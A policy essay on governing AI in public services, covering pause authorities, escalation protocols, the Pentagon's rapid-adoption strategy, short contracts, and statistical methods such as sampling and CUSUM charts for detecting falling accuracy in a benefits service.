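The federal committee may look at a serious incident only after the agency has finished its own response and repairs, so its work can help other agencies avoid the same mistake but cannot shorten the failure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* leaves risk monitoring to the agencies. But according to the APS Academy, which trains public servants, agencies must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency. The government should therefore already have much of the list of high-risk uses that a body with stronger powers would need.

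A more senior Australian committee has rules that would suit a pause authority better. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Secretaries Digital and Data Committee* (2025) allows the committee to make decisions within its remit and to consider matters between its meetings, which it must hold at least four times a year. However, the committee deals with digital and data matters generally, and its substantive recommendations still go to the Secretaries Board.

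The audit committee of Australia's parliament recommended a joint committee, established by law, to oversee how the government and public service manage AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*. By August 2026 both houses had created a joint select committee on AI, but Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* describes a much broader brief that includes the economy and national security. Such a committee can question ministers about a failure, but it is unlikely to detect one in, for example, a benefits office.

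In the United States, members of both parties have proposed a review board for cyber security and AI after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 18 November). Agencies cannot refer anything to the board unless Congress passes the bill. The European Union's scientific panel already exists, but it advises on general-purpose AI models rather than on particular public services.

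### An escalation protocol for the benefits service

A standing body with the power to pause would still need to hear about failures in time. In Australia, a recent cyber incident involving OpenAI's technology affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method.

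The review also found that officials' well-tested procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to identify a novel AI incident. Because nobody was sure how novel this one was, the government did not consider its wider implications early on. The review recommended that the government consider making AI safety reports compulsory, with time limits. A warning about a department's own AI making wrong decisions, which is a different kind of incident, can also stall because staff do not know what kind of problem they have or who is responsible for it.

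An escalation protocol is a written rule that sets out which evidence goes to whom, how soon, and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose staff in the benefits service check 100 randomly chosen decisions every week and normally find about three errors. Eight or more errors would trigger an alert. If the true error rate were still 3%, chance alone would trigger an alert about once every two years. The time limits below are illustrative.

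| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software notifies the service manager and the review body's duty officer | At once | Software also notifies their deputies |
| First response | The manager pauses the AI or explains in writing why not | 4 working hours | The duty officer decides without the manager's reply |
| Temporary pause | The duty officer orders a pause or accepts the manager's reasons | 4 more working hours | The pause begins automatically |
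| Confirmation | Three members of the review body confirm, narrow or end the pause | 5 working days | The pause lapses |

The alert is triggered by the number of errors, so nobody has to work out the cause before passing it on. It should include the exact model version, the date of the last known change, the number of urgent cases and the number of staff who can decide claims by hand. The duty officer is a named person on a rota, with a named deputy. The officer can pause only part of the system, for example by letting the AI go on helping with approvals while caseworkers make every refusal themselves.

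If the alert arrives at nine on a Monday morning, the officer must decide by about five that afternoon. Even if switching the AI off took another day, there would be only about 40 extra wrong decisions after the alert, at 20 per working day. With the six-week response assumed earlier, there would be 600.

During the five days before the confirmation meeting, staff can collect better evidence by rechecking another 400 recent decisions. At ten minutes each, this would take about 67 hours, or two people working for most of a week. They would expect to find about 12 mistakes at the old error rate and about 32 at the new one, so the three members could then be fairly confident about whether the fault was real. If it wasn't, the service would have lost about a week of AI assistance.

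If the duty officer does not respond, the AI stops, because a short pause is usually easier to undo than a batch of wrong refusals. The AI starts again if the review body does not respond, since a queue should not keep growing just because three people failed to meet. Restarting by default could put a faulty system back into use, but the weekly checks would continue, and a fault of this size would probably set off another alert within two weeks. The body should also have to publish every lapse, so that it can't quietly let difficult cases expire.

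### Whether such a body would be too slow or know too little

Critics have good reason to expect a standing body to be slow, given the record of those that exist today. The UK panel held two meetings in its first four months, and the New South Wales committee dealt with about one project a month. The protocol avoids this delay by having a duty officer make the first decision, but that requires paid staff on a rota, which an unpaid panel cannot provide.

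The workload could also be heavy. If each of the 51 high-impact uses that the US Department of Homeland Security listed in January had an alert like the one in the benefits example, the department would get about 28 false alarms a year from chance alone. A body covering a whole government would need many more officers than any current committee has members, or would have to limit itself to the systems that could do the most damage.

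The objection that outsiders know too little about the service is harder to answer. Schmitz and colleagues found that officials reported better results when oversight specialists worked inside project teams. They conclude that much of the responsibility for overseeing AI agents must move to the departments that use them, since agents would generate too many events for a separate unit to handle. This supports local control more than an outside body. But Schmitz and colleagues would keep some central oversight, partly because agents may influence the judgement of the staff who both use and oversee them.

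Sanchez-Graells replies to critics of his proposed authority that most of their objections apply equally to public buyers. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to leave regulation to procurement teams, but it is less convincing as a reply to a service manager, who may know which claimants will run out of money if the queue grows.

The protocol deals with part of this problem by requiring consultation with the manager first and figures on urgent cases. An outsider can judge whether the error rate has passed an agreed limit about as well as the manager. But the body would need someone who has done the work, such as a former caseworker, to judge whether a pause would do more harm than the fault. The defaults would also have to vary between services. An automatic pause at five in the afternoon may be reasonable for benefit claims but dangerous for a tool that helps a hospital decide which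 patients to see first.

### Who answers for a pause

Australian officials have designed their committees so that it stays clear who is accountable. Lucy Poole, the Digital Transformation Agency's deputy chief executive, said that the federal committee would not "replace agency accountability". If an outside officer could stop a service, the manager might blame the officer for the resulting queue, and the officer might blame the manager for supplying poor information.

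Advice can also make it unclear who is accountable. When things go wrong, an agency that consulted an expert committee can point to the consultation, even if it ignored much of the advice, and the experts can say that they only advised.

A body with the power to pause the programme would make it easier to say who decided what, provided the rules are explicit. The duty officer would answer for ordering or refusing a pause, and would have to give written reasons either way. The three members would answer for extending a pause. The manager would remain responsible for the accuracy of the figures and for having a workable way to deliver the service without the AI. A minister would still have to explain the queue to parliament, and would reasonably want a way to challenge a pause that seemed mistaken.

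Even a quick and well-informed body could do little after pausing a system. A duty officer can stop a faulty system but cannot find the money to repair it, or release the department from a contract with three years left.

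## The view that programmes should be shortened instead

People who favour shorter programmes would rather change how governments fund and buy AI than argue over who may order a pause. They want small steps that officials can reverse cheaply, with a new decision after each one. If a department buys a service for six months at a time, the arrangement ends unless somebody renews it, so the department has less need of someone who can interrupt it than it would with three years left on a contract.

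Delay also does harm. Suppose a new model version would cut the error rate in the benefits example from 3% to 2%. Each week the department spent approving it would result in 20 more wrong decisions, or 1,040 over a year. Few claimants would complain, because they would not know that a better model existed. Officials worried about a new model's faults can easily forget that the old model, which stays in use while they deliberate, also has faults.

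Two consultancies blame the way governments approve technology. Nous Group's *The assurance paradox* describes a government team that used AI agents to find more than 4,000 hours a year of recoverable staff time, within four weeks and for well under $100,000. Staged approval can easily take longer than such a project, so some of the benefit is lost before work may start. *Rewiring the public sector*, a McKinsey article by Vuppala, Roberts and colleagues, objects to committees that review a finished system, because by then its designers have usually settled which data to use, what the system may decide and how people can appeal. Both firms sell governments advice on adopting AI, and Nous's example comes from its own client work.

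### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has taken this view further than any of the civilian bodies described so far. Under an AI strategy that its head, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January, it aims to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a primary criterion for buying models in future (Department of War, 2026).

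The strategy treats military AI as a race and tells the department to consider moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment usually means how far an AI does what people intend. Hegseth had already applied the same reasoning to weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In other words, he would rather see some purchases fail than leave troops waiting for equipment. A benefits office is not racing an enemy, so the argument applies there only to the extent that slow approval harms claimants.

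Seven "pace-setting projects" were to go first, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI work, must measure how quickly each project deploys its tools and report the results every month. It must also measure how much staff use each tool and how much the tool helps their work. The department will rely largely on those figures to decide which tools get more money and which to withdraw.

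The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It can refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The strategy's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring rules, but also test and evaluation and the authority to operate, which is the security approval a system needs before it joins a government network. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of Hegseth's launch speech, reports that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

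The board has much of what the British and Australian review committees lack, including a monthly meeting, real power and a quick route to senior officials. A government can evidently set up a fast standing body when it wants one, but this one exists to lift checks. M-25-21 requires a civilian Chief AI Officer to justify each waiver in writing, while the Pentagon's strategy does not require written reasons from the board. The strategy also gives no one a matching power to pause a model that starts to go wrong.

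A companion memorandum covers funding, which neither a service manager nor a duty officer can provide. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* explains that each head of a group of purchasing programmes must set aside money for rapid upgrades, starting with the fiscal year 2028 budget. That year begins in October 2027, nearly 21 months after Hegseth signed the strategy.

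### What the Pentagon has done since

So far the department has missed its 30-day target wherever public dates allow a comparison. The fairest test is an update to a model it already used. GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available there in April, after several weeks as a preview. A Google executive said at the time that users were getting it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

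Models from new suppliers took much longer. In January Hegseth promised that xAI's Grok would arrive later that month. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for the portal began in February, and that an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. Both models went live on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

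A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model for the portal was "arduous". One agency builds a separate computing environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Eight weeks is quick by the department's standards. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no defence decision-maker reported a wait under six months.

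Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. In June a presidential memorandum had repeated the demand for new models within a month. It also called for standard testing methods but directed no money to checking that models were reliable. Congress had separately authorised a place to test AI safely, a team to evaluate it and a committee to decide who is accountable for overseeing it. The department set up none of them by their deadlines. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he and Kane do not oppose the strategy's aim and think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

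Staff have taken up the tools. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 1.3 million people were using GenAI.mil by April, and more than 2 million used it in a single week in September. The portal is a great success by the strategy's own measure of use, but that measure is weak evidence of how often the models are wrong.

### Small projects and short contracts in the UK

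The UK government has tried small steps without the wartime language. Under its AI Exemplars programme, departments could pilot projects, learn from them and then expand or drop them. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, and that a health service fund has supported millions of scans.

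Expanding the pilots was slow and took a lot of staff time. Teams struggled to show early on that a tool was worth having, and they ran into problems with data, contracts and procurement. Departments often did similar work without sharing it. The government has therefore decided to concentrate on a smaller number of large projects.

That decision is a problem for the view that short projects can substitute for the power to pause. Small pilots helped officials find out what AI could do, but the government expects most of the benefit to come from large systems, which are harder to reverse. A national service that has reorganised its staff around AI can't return to its old way of working as easily as a probation officer who loses an experimental note-taker can return to typing.

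Alan Brown, a professor at the University of Exeter, proposes that AI contracts worth more than £500,000 should run for at most two years at first, with a compulsory review before any extension (University of Exeter, *Plan to reform institutions vital to UK's AI ambitions, expert says*). If CMS had followed this rule for WISeR, the companies' first agreements would end in December 2027 instead of December 2028.

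At Anthropic's recent pace, a model could still go through nine or ten versions in two years. A two-year limit would do more to help a department leave a poor supplier than to catch a poor update. It would also work only if departments could buy a replacement quickly. Officials from five US agencies named traditional acquisition timeframes among the challenges of buying AI, according to the Government Accountability Office. If finding a new supplier takes a year, a department with a two-year contract has to start looking halfway through, with only a year of evidence about the current one.

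Brown does not expect short contracts to be enough. He also wants a statutory AI Coordination Authority that is independent of departments and can hold them to account.

### Testing a model in 30 days

For a narrow task, 30 days can be plenty. Before the benefits service adopts a new version, two people could check the version's answers on 400 past claims within a week, and 400 claims are enough to reveal a rise in errors from 3% to 8%. Software could do most of the checking much faster with a set of claims whose correct answers were already on file, although Tennison reported that public bodies often lack such sets.

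A longer test isn't always better, because testing delays good versions as well as keeping out bad ones. Suppose nine in ten new versions cut the error rate from 3% to 2%, and the tenth raises it to 8%. Without testing, the bad version would cause about 820 extra wrong decisions in a service with monthly reviews and a six-week response. The table gives the average effect per new version, assuming the test always catches the bad one.

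| Length of test | Wrong decisions caused by delay | Wrong decisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 18 | 82 |
| 4 weeks | 72 | 82 |
| 52 weeks | 936 | 82 |

On these invented figures, a year-long approval does more than ten times as much harm as it prevents, and even a four-week one is only just worthwhile. But if the service reviewed its AI annually, a bad version would cause 3,200 extra wrong decisions. Testing would then prevent 320 on average, and a four-week test would be easy to justify. Departments that check their live systems less often therefore need to test more beforehand.

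This calculation supports much of the case for speed, but it assumes that officials can recognise a correct answer and have someone to check for it. Staff use GenAI.mil for such a wide range of work that no single test could cover it. For military targeting, the stakes are higher and there is little public evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 Maven, a system that finds objects in images, correctly identified 60% of them, compared with 84% for human analysts. No newer comparison is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether later versions match human analysts.

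The Pentagon is also short of testers. Its Responsible AI office, which is supposed to help make AI systems safe and trustworthy, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), so some of the neglect began before Hegseth's strategy. Both findings come from a GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The department agreed with the audit's recommendations to address the office's staffing needs and set how often the council meets.

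Hegseth had also cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that independently oversees weapons testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive tests, cannot supply staff to carry them out.

Supporters of speed can reply that testing should become faster. In October the US Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a platform for approving software more quickly, and planned to add leading AI models to speed up its security tests (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). That would help with security but would not show whether a model gives accurate answers.

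Kane and Chaudhry would give fast-changing models provisional security approval by default and monitor them afterwards, but they would still require an independent test of whether each model does what its supplier promises. This seems better than a single 30-day deadline for everything, because a department can disconnect a model that proves insecure but cannot undo a strike on the wrong building caused by a model that doesn't work as promised.

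### More replacements, more to check

Replacing models frequently also gives officials more changes to check. Suppose again that one new version in ten is bad. A benefits service that changes its model once a year and reviews it annually would make an average of 320 extra wrong decisions a year. If it changed models five times a year, a bad version would run for only about ten weeks before being replaced, but each of the five new versions would have a one-in-ten chance of being bad. The average would rise to about 520. To bring it back to 320, the service would have to end each failure in about six and a half weeks, without waiting for the next version.

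A department could manage that with the weekly checks and escalation protocol described earlier. But it would then rely on close monitoring and on someone with the power to act, both of which short programmes were supposed to make less necessary. Faster replacement therefore strengthens the case for a pause authority.

The Pentagon's monitoring of AI seems uneven. GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). On 1 May the department also went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. If all eight released new versions as often as Anthropic does, officials would have about 40 versions a year to consider.

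One new model version can also change many tools at once. By April, staff had built more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil. If the department moved them all to a new model, checking each for ten minutes would take nearly 17,000 hours. Many of the agents probably do trivial jobs, so officials could reasonably check only the important ones, but they would first have to identify them.

Besides cutting failures short, frequent replacement has another safety advantage. A department that changes models every two months has practised the procedure, keeps its systems compatible with more than one model and may find it easier to return to an earlier version. The Pentagon's strategy calls for this kind of flexibility, with parts that the department can swap at commercial speed.

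### Decisions to stop

In 2026 the UK government stopped four of its small AI projects. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) describes a letter in which Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee about the closures. Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Redbox helped civil servants prepare briefings, Caddy assisted advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard supported pharmacists. The government had launched them in January 2025, so none lasted much more than 16 months. Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations, will continue.

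Murray said the pilots had shown AI could make offices more efficient, but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. Closing them also freed expert staff for work on social housing and education. These are sensible reasons to end a project, and a government tied to a five-year programme might have gone on paying for tools it no longer needed. But Murray did not say any of the four had been making too many mistakes.

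For similar reasons, the Pentagon's CDAO is closing GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its data into GenAI.mil. Like Redbox, GAMECHANGER was fairly easy to give up because staff had something else to use. A benefits office whose AI has become less accurate may have no replacement, which would make it much harder for its manager to stop using the system.

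The Pentagon took months to drop an AI supplier, even though officials had fast-tracked the move. Early in 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August. In September, about seven months after the order, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. In the benefits example, a faulty model that stayed in use for seven months would make about 3,000 extra wrong decisions.

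Classified military networks are unusually hard to change, and a benefits office could probably switch systems sooner. But a short contract makes a system reversible only if the department has kept another way of doing the work.

Brown's compulsory review would at least prevent a contract from continuing because nobody thought about it. But the officials reviewing it may also depend on the system, and extending a contract is easier than replacing a supplier. To refuse an extension for poor performance, they would need figures on how accurate the system was when the contract began and how accurate it is now. The published results of the AI Exemplars count meetings and scans, so they would not provide those figures.

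## How quickly a fall in performance can be detected

A service manager, a duty officer and an official deciding whether to renew a contract all need to know how accurate the AI is now compared with before. In the benefits example, a bad update raises the error rate from 3% to 8%, so each week they wait for that evidence results in 100 extra wrong decisions.

### Where the evidence comes from

If the supplier announces an update in advance, the department can test the new version and may detect a fall in performance before using it to decide claims. Appeals are the slowest source of evidence. If claimants have a month to appeal and the office takes two months to decide, the first successful appeals would come about 13 weeks after the update, when the service had already made 1,300 extra wrong decisions. The times in the table are illustrative.

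| Evidence | When it might arrive | Failures it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's notice | Before the change, or never | Drift and unannounced changes |
| Fixed test set | Within a day of each run | Drift |
| Random sample of live decisions | One to three weeks | Small rises, and faults that affect few people |
| Complaints | Several weeks | Mistakes that claimants do not recognise |
| Appeals | About three months | Wrong approvals, and refusals that claimants accept |

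A fixed test set is a collection of past claims whose correct answers are on file. Software can run it after each known update, or every night. Because the claims never change, a lasting change in the results points to a change in the model, its settings or its filters. A nightly run can reveal an update that the supplier never announced. However, the test set cannot detect drift, in which new claims come to differ from old ones, because it contains only past claims.

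Test results also vary a little by chance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, notes that AI systems can give different answers to the same input. A department should run the test set several times at the start to learn how much the results normally vary.

When a supplier announces an update, staff can compare the old and new versions on the same claims with little work. They need to check only the claims on which the versions make different yes-or-no decisions, because the others can't reveal which version is more accurate. Suppose the new version makes errors on 4% of claims instead of 3%. Out of 2,000 past claims, it might get 30 wrong that the old version got right, and 10 right that the old version got wrong. Staff could check those 40 in under seven hours. If the versions were equally accurate,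 a split at least that bad for the new one would happen in about one in 900 comparisons. Staff can do this only if the supplier keeps the old version available long enough to run the comparison.

Staff may notice a problem within days, but their impressions can mislead. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Colorado of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and it seemed to improve on past figures, but it saved no time compared with the control group.

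Evidence from outside government can take much longer. In November 2024, journalists exposed bias in a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to look for benefit fraud. According to Computer Weekly, the agency suspended the model after the data protection regulator became involved in June 2025. The full delay was longer than the seven months after publication, because the model was already in use when the journalists began investigating.

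### How many decisions staff need to check

A random sample of live decisions can reveal a fault whatever its cause, including drift. The cost depends mainly on how small a fault officials want to find. A standard formula gives the number of decisions, n, that they need to check:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the higher rate that officials want to detect. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for rises, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁.

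For a rise in the error rate from 3% to 8%, n is about 104 decisions, which would take about 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. For a rise from 3% to 4%, n is about 1,985, which is nearly every decision the service makes in a week and would take about 330 hours to check. The smaller rise still causes 20 extra wrong decisions a week, or more than 1,000 a year.

A serious fault can also look like a small one if it affects only some people. Suppose the error rate rises to 8% only for claimants with a particular disability, who make up a tenth of all claimants. The overall rate then rises from 3% to 3.5%, and officials would need to check about 7,600 decisions to detect it. If they looked at the group separately, 104 of its claims would be enough. But a random sample of 100 claims a week contains only about ten from the group, so collecting 104 would take more than ten weeks. Departments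 that know which groups are most at risk should check more claims from those groups.

All these figures assume that reviewers are always right. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary on the NIST report, notes that correct answers are often unavailable on a large scale in live services. Somebody therefore has to decide what the right answer was. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly mark 5% of correct decisions as errors, the sample needed to detect the rise to 8% grows from 104 to about 340. Most of that increase comes from the correct decisions marked as wrong. Having a second person check every apparent error would reduce the increase with little extra work, because there are so few apparent errors.

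### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each test, so the risk grows as tests are repeated. If officials run an independent test each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. On average they would get between two and three. A manager who has already paused the service for two false alarms will probably hesitate to pause it again.

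One solution is to divide the 5% across all 52 tests, so that each has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But each test then requires much stronger evidence, so the weekly sample must grow from 104 to about 230 to keep an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 8%. Checking that many takes about 38 hours a week, roughly a full-time job.

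The escalation protocol described earlier sets an alert at eight errors in 100 decisions, a compromise that takes fewer resources. It rarely gives a false alarm and has a 55% chance of catching the rise to 8% in any one week. But like any separate weekly test, it does not use results from earlier weeks. Seven errors every week for two months would never trigger an alert, even though such a run would be very unlikely at the normal error rate.

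### Keeping a running total

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that earlier evidence. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s to notice when a machine is going out of adjustment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, describes CUSUM charts as effective at catching subtle, gradual changes.

Each week, staff add the number of errors they found to the running total and subtract an allowance slightly above the number they would normally expect. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. In symbols,

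Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

where Sₜ is the total after week t, Xₜ is that week's errors and k is the allowance. In the benefits service, which normally has about three errors in 100, k could be four, with an alert when the total reaches six. If staff found five errors one week, six the next and seven the week after, the total would go from one to three to six. The chart would give an alert even though no single week reached eight.

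The table compares this chart with the eight-error rule, using the same 100 decisions a week. The figures are averages, calculated from the probability of each weekly result, with the total starting at zero.

| True error rate | Eight errors in a week | Running total of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no fault) | A false alarm every 94 weeks | A false alarm every 144 weeks |
| 4% | Alert after 21 weeks | Alert after 16 weeks |
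| 5% | Alert after 8 weeks | Alert after 6 weeks |
| 8% | Alert after 1.8 weeks | Alert after 2.1 weeks |

The running total gives fewer false alarms and detects small rises sooner, but is slightly slower to detect the large one. A department could use both rules, though it would then get more false alarms than with either alone. Neither rule quickly detects a rise to only 4%.

Choosing an alert threshold is partly a judgement about harm. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three CUSUM thresholds for detecting a growing gap in how well models that predict patients' disease risk work for different groups. Across 48 runs, no threshold caught every failure. The highest gave no false alarms in one group of patients, but the study warns that it is not necessarily best, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients during the longer delay. The study recommends no default threshold, so each hospital would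 have to weigh the harm from delay against the work that false alarms create.

The average delay reported in *KAISEN* counts only the failures that the chart eventually caught, so a strict threshold that misses the hardest cases can look faster than it is. Departments comparing monitoring systems should ask suppliers how many failures their monitoring missed as well as how quickly it found the rest.

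An alert does not identify the cause. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) develops a CUSUM chart that compares a model's predicted probabilities with what later happens. It lists several possible reasons for an alert, including a new model version, use in a setting the model was not trained for, and new kinds of cases. If the new cases appear only occasionally, the alert may take longer. In the benefits service, running a test set every night would help narrow down the cause. If the chart gives an alert but the test results have not changed, drift is more likely than an update.

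### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers faced a similar problem decades ago. They wanted to stop a trial early if a new drug was harming patients, but the more often they checked the results, the more likely they were to be misled by chance. If the drug has no effect, checking a trial five times as the data build up, each time at the usual 5% significance level, gives about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one.

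Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial's sponsor. The committee sees results comparing the treatments, which the researchers running the trial usually do not. Before it starts work, a written plan sets out when it will look at the results and how strong the evidence must be each time to justify stopping the trial. These thresholds are called stopping boundaries.

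In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a popular boundary that requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and becomes less strict as data build up. It can be adapted to the first five weeks after an update to the benefits system, with staff checking 100 decisions a week. Officials would act if the total number of errors reached 10 after one week, 13 after two, 16 after three, 19 after four or 22 after five, which is seven more than expected in each case. The chance of a false alarm over the five weeks would be about 6%, compared with 23% for five separate weekly tests at the 5% level. If the error rate had risen to 8%, officials would detect the rise within two weeks about four times in five.

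Unlike a trial, a public service carries on, so the department could start a new five-week count after every update and use a CUSUM chart throughout to look for drift.

Trials also have a control group, which most public services lack. If the error rate rises because this month's claims are unusually difficult, the rise will look the same on a chart as one caused by a fault in the AI. Ho and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to have people decide a random sample of cases without AI. In the benefits service, setting aside 5% of claims would give 100 a week for comparison. If caseworkers were making more mistakes on those claims too, harder claims would be a likely explanation. Setting claims aside would also keep some staff in practice at deciding them by hand.

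The committees are an encouraging precedent for supporters of a standing body, because they show that outsiders can monitor something important without running it, if they receive the data directly and agree on the limits beforehand. But they normally only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor makes the final decision. They also treat the limits as guidance, because they must weigh side effects and other evidence that a single number leaves out. An automatic pause would therefore go further than most trials do.

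### What governments ask departments to monitor

The Danish Business Authority, which runs the country's company register, was an early public-sector user of AI and has one of the best-documented systems for checking it. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes four frameworks developed there, for clarifying what a model does and its impact, planning evaluations, supporting them, and retraining the model. Nagbøl and Müller tested the approach on nine of the authority's models. A later version, *X-RAI* (2024), is for professionals in any organisation and came out of six years of collaboration between the authority and the IT University of Copenhagen.

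*The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) presents the authority's practice as a model for others. An agency can evidently keep up such evaluation for years and for several models at once. The authority helped pay for the research, contributing nearly a million kroner according to the IT University of Copenhagen, so an independent check of how quickly the agency detects failures would be useful.

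*Statement 38*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, contains 12 criteria. It requires agencies to test AI periodically after deployment, measure drift against metrics chosen in advance, and monitor error rates. Staff must understand when, why and how to intervene. The statement also suggests looking for missing data, such as groups of people who aren't using a system. These people wouldn't appear in a sample of decisions or a count of appeals. But the statement lets each agency decide how often to test, how large the samples should be, and what error rate calls for action.

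UK government testers published a beta version of an AI testing framework in June 2025. The framework has 11 principles, including monitoring for change over time, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office. Departments choose tests from a set of modules to suit the type of AI and the level of risk.

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model released in May, is much more specific. It sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, from R1 (low) to R4 (critical), and puts benefits triage in R3. It also lists five kinds of change that must trigger a review. The table gives the main responses for the top two tiers.

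| Change | R3, high risk | R4, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or settings | Approval by a change board, then a limited release | The same, plus a rehearsed rollback |
| Retraining | Full re-evaluation and expert review | Independent revalidation |
| New version of the department's own model | Release to 5% of use, then 25%, then all | Covered by quarterly re-certification |
| Supplier changes the model | Pause and revalidate | Halt the service until revalidated and signed off |
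| Update to the documents the AI consults | Expert panel and factual checks | Experts, independent evaluation and a check of citations |

When a supplier makes a change, the service is under a "presumption to pause" until officials have revalidated it. This would give departments a strong reason to insist on contracts that let them keep the old version while they test the new one. If the benefits service had to pause for a week each time its supplier released a model, at Anthropic's recent pace it would be without AI for four or five weeks a year. The rule also bans silent updates, but a department can only pause for a change it knows about, so it still needs something like the nightly test set.

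CDDO also sets accuracy floors below which a service must pause. For R3 the floor is 92% on a test set, so up to 8% of answers may be wrong. If the benefits service's error rate on that test jumped from 3% to 8%, the service would still just meet the floor. A fixed minimum is useful for deciding whether a system is good enough to launch, but a service that normally does much better needs a second limit based on its own record. Departments may set stricter floors, and the department running the benefits service should do so.

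A drift alert triggers a pause if it goes more than one "cycle" without action, and a growing gap in accuracy between groups triggers one after two cycles. CDDO does not specify how long a cycle is. With weekly checks the pause would come quickly, but with quarterly checks a single cycle would allow 1,300 extra wrong decisions. Departments must report the most serious incidents to senior officials and a central AI board within 24 hours, but this deadline helps only once somebody has noticed the incident.

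### Knowing what normal looks like

Officials can recognise a fall in accuracy only if somebody measured the system's accuracy earlier. Chakraborty (*Beyond the Questionnaire*, 2026) argues that UK departments put most of their effort into approving AI before launch and should treat activation, when the system goes live, as a separate stage. During activation, staff would record the kinds of cases that come in, measure accuracy, set alert thresholds and formally hand the system from the project team to the people who run the service. Monitoring would follow, and lessons from incidents would be shared across departments.

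Chakraborty compared the UK government's AI Playbook, the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the OECD's AI principles to see whether existing guidance covers this. All four deal with risks before launch, but only the EU law has much on setting a baseline at activation, and its coverage is partial. None provides a full mechanism for passing lessons from one public body to another. Chakraborty also wants procurement standards to require change logs good enough to reveal silent updates.

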